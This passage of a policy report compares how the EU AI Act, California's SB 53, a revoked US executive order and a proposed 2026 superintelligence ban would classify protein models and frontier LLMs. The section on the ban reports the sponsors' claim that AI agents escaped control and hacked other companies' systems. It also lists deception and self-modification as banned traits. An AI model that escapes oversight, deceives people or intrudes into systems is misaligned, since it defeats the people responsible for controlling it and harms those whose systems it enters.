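ESMC 6B, Biohub's largest protein language model, is a harder case. Under the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, are general enough to qualify. ESMC fits this description, with six billion parameters and billions of training sequences, so a literal reading of the preamble would make it a general-purpose model. The guidelines quote this passage but add the condition about outputs, which ESMC does not meet. It produces strings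 of letters, but these represent amino acids and can't be used to explain or argue anything. ESMC is therefore probably outside the definition. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### ESM3 and systemic risk

The case for including a protein model is stronger for ESM3, which can generate a protein's sequence, structure or function. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reports that training the largest version took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOPs, about ten times the Commission's threshold. ESM3 doesn't generate human language or images, so it fails the output condition and could qualify only through the exception for versatile models.

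Whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose AI model depends on what counts as a distinct task. A protein chemist would say that predicting a structure, designing an enzyme and identifying a protein's function are different tasks, but they all belong to a single field, whereas an LLM can discuss contract law and repair software. The European Commission's guidelines do not resolve this. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that "significant generality" remains undefined, and suggests that the Commission may have left it vague on purpose because the technology changes so quickly.

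*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, would put ESM3 in an even stricter category. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs in total. The developer must then evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in this category, and an annex to the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission may consider.

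However, the Commission can do this only to a model that already counts as general-purpose. If ESM3 is too narrow for that category, the Commission can't use these powers on it, whatever its biological risks. The legal argument about ESM3 is therefore mostly about how general it is, even though people want to regulate it because it might be dangerous.

### Research and combined systems

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems or models that developers create and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. AlphaFold 2 has a good claim to this exemption. AlphaFold 3's status is less clear, because Isomorphic Labs also uses the technology in commercial drug design. One could argue that designing a drug is still research and development, or that a company designing drugs to sell also has a commercial purpose. A general LLM doesn't qualify just because a scientist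 uses it in the laboratory, because its developer offers it for many other purposes.

The exemption depends on a model's purpose rather than its dangers. Even if a court decided that a protein language model was general-purpose, its developer could still argue that it was exempt because it existed only for research.

Calpha, the LLM with a structure model attached, raises the question of who is responsible for a combined system. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Calpha's developers adjusted all 9 billion of the LLM's parameters over 2 billion tokens, which by the usual formula took

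6 × 9 billion × 2 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOPs.

If the original model had just reached 10^23 FLOPs, a third of that would be about 3.3 × 10^22, or 300 times as much. A laboratory that teaches an existing LLM to work with proteins therefore wouldn't normally become responsible for it as a new general-purpose model.

### American thresholds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines generality with a much higher compute threshold. It covers "frontier models", which must meet all these conditions:

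- The developer trained the model on a broad data set.
- The developer designed it for generality of output.
- People can adapt it to a wide range of distinct tasks.
- Its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 requires developers of the models it covers to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A structure-prediction model would remain outside SB 53 even if its training took 10^27 operations, because it isn't designed for general output.

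President Biden's executive order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. Epoch AI found soon afterwards that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from the Chinese company BioMap, had used about six times the lower threshold. No biological model came close to the general threshold of 10^26.

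President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so its reporting rules no longer apply. They are still useful for comparison because they singled out a type of specialised model by its training data, regardless of whether it could do anything else.

### Four models under the rules

These classifications use the estimates of training compute from earlier in the report. Grok-3, at over 10^26 FLOPs, stands in for a frontier LLM.

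| Rule | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | ESMC 6B | Frontier LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs | 3 × 10^21 | Roughly 10^23 | 2.37 × 10^23 | Over 10^26 |
| AI system (OECD and EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model (EU) | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Systemic risk presumed (EU) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frontier model (SB 53) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting under order 14110 (revoked) | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

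The EU treats a model as one component of an AI system, so the first "yes" for AlphaFold 3 applies to the model together with the software or web server people use to run it.

It is unclear whether the revoked order covered AlphaFold 3. The model's estimated compute is too uncertain to show whether it exceeded the 10^23 threshold. AlphaFold 3 also learned from both structures and sequences, and the order didn't explain how to decide which was primary. ESMC is a much clearer case, since it learned from sequences alone and used more than twice the threshold amount of compute. Biohub might still have argued that a non-profit was not one of the "companies" that had to report.

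A test of compute alone and a test of generality alone disagree about ESMC. They also disagree about small LLMs. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^22 FLOPs:

| | Does many kinds of task | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOPs | Frontier LLM | ESMC 6B |
| Under 10^23 FLOPs | Llama 2 7B | AlphaFold 2 |

Llama 2 7B can answer questions, translate and write simple programs, but a compute rule set at 10^23 floating-point operations would exclude it and include ESMC. A generality rule would do the opposite. The generality rule fits better if legislators are worried about a chatbot that gives bad advice on many subjects, but only the compute rule would bring ESMC to a regulator's attention.

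Some American bills rely on compute alone. Senate bill S. 2938 defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. Today this would cover only very large models, most of them LLMs. But if the training compute of protein language models kept growing 3.7-fold a year from ESMC's level, one of them would pass 10^25 FLOPs in about three years and 10^26 in under five. The bill's definition would then cover both LLMs and protein language models without amendment.

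Compute thresholds also put similar LLMs in different legal categories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOPs by the estimate given earlier, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Act counts all of a model's training, so post-training may well push the total above that threshold. The pretraining figure is about a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

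### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers can easily modify to do so. The bill's text, which followed on 23 September, is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover AI that could plan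 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

AlphaFold 2 far exceeds human ability in one domain, but it meets neither version of the definition because it works only in that domain. A frontier LLM might already meet the September summary's definition, since it matches or beats most people on many kinds of question. The final wording is harder to meet, and whether an LLM meets it depends on which tasks a regulator counts, because LLMs' scores vary so much between tests.

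The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons among these characteristics.

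| Test in the bill | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | ESMC 6B | Frontier LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people in most domains or tasks | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Trained with at least 10^25 operations | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has a precursor characteristic | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on "uplift" | Yes, by the sponsors' account |

A system needs only one of the listed characteristics, so the last row could bring a specialised biology model under a law against superintelligence, even if the model isn't general, should a court decide that it gave real help with designing weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors probably don't mean to cover ordinary protein research. But a developer would have to rely on how regulators interpreted "uplift".

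*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill's list of banned characteristics would outlaw models already in use. The list covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, beginning with the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. When the sponsors announced the bill, they wrote that current models can already automate research and hack into computers. By the sponsors' own description, the leading companies would be breaking the law. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless or intentional violations.

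The sponsors may see this breadth as necessary. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill's purpose is to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control". It cites cases in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. If the aim is to stop development before superintelligence exists, the law has to cover what comes before it. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill for similar reasons. *Reason* is right that the list covers far more than the bill's title suggests, but that objection is weaker for anyone who thinks today's systems are already too hard to control.

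Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the permanent ban as too broad. He was writing about the 3 September announcement, before the sponsors narrowed the definition. His warning that AI is hard to measure against people also applies to the later version, since somebody would have to choose and count the tasks to apply the phrase "most domains or tasks". Marcus also thinks a ban by the United States alone would leave the country behind. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban wouldn't depend on them.

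Marcus instead recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, whose case for "tool AI" the previous section described. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies could keep developing narrow tools, as well as systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They would have to show an independent authority that they can control systems combining more intelligence, generality and autonomy before building them. This would protect AlphaFold more clearly than the bill does. But it would also allow narrow tools regardless of their purpose, which is a problem in biology.

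### Risks from specialised biological models

Sanders's office also mentions that people have used AI to create new viruses. This is a reasonable worry, but creating them doesn't require superintelligence. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used genome language models to design working viruses that infect bacteria but not people. Genome models learn from DNA much as ESMC learns from proteins, and they can't hold a conversation or run a company. Only months before the researchers designed these viruses, a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that no existing AI tool could design a new virus.

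Biosecurity specialists call such systems biological design tools. The researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that an LLM might help more people find and apply existing knowledge, while a design tool might help a trained specialist make something more harmful than anything found in nature. Rules based on generality target the first risk and can miss the second. The two risks could also combine, since an LLM agent can run a specialised model for someone who wouldn't know how to use it.

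None of the rules still in force in the first classification table requires ESMC's developer to test it for biological risks, so such tests are mostly voluntary. Biohub's safety team assesses models before release. It measured how much ESMC improved performance on specific tasks relevant to misuse. After also assessing ESMFold2, Biohub decided to publish the parameters and code of both models. On its own free platform, Biohub detects and restricts requests that involve controlled pathogens and toxins.

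Publishing the parameters lets any laboratory check the models, adapt them and run them on its own computers. But the platform's restrictions don't apply to a downloaded copy, and Biohub can't recall one if a later study finds a serious risk. The assessment before release therefore matters more than for a model that people can use only through a company's website. Biohub did that assessment itself, as most developers do. Under a reporting rule like the one in order 14110, it would at least have had to tell the government that the model existed.

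Other developers have taken different precautions. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 specialists, including biosecurity experts, before it released AlphaFold 3. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for its Evo 2 genome model, and EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences and certain toxins from the data for the open version of ESM3. Removing such data makes a model less useful for research on dangerous viruses, such as the Virtual Lab's work on COVID-19.

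Governments can also act when a design is made into a physical substance. A sequence on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the molecule, and laboratories usually order the DNA for it from specialist companies, many of which check both the sequence and the customer. In 2024 the US government drew up rules under Executive Order 14110 requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that make these checks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. Screening can't catch every dangerous order, but it applies in the same way whether the sequence came from an LLM, a protein language model or a person, so nobody has to decide what kind of AI was involved.
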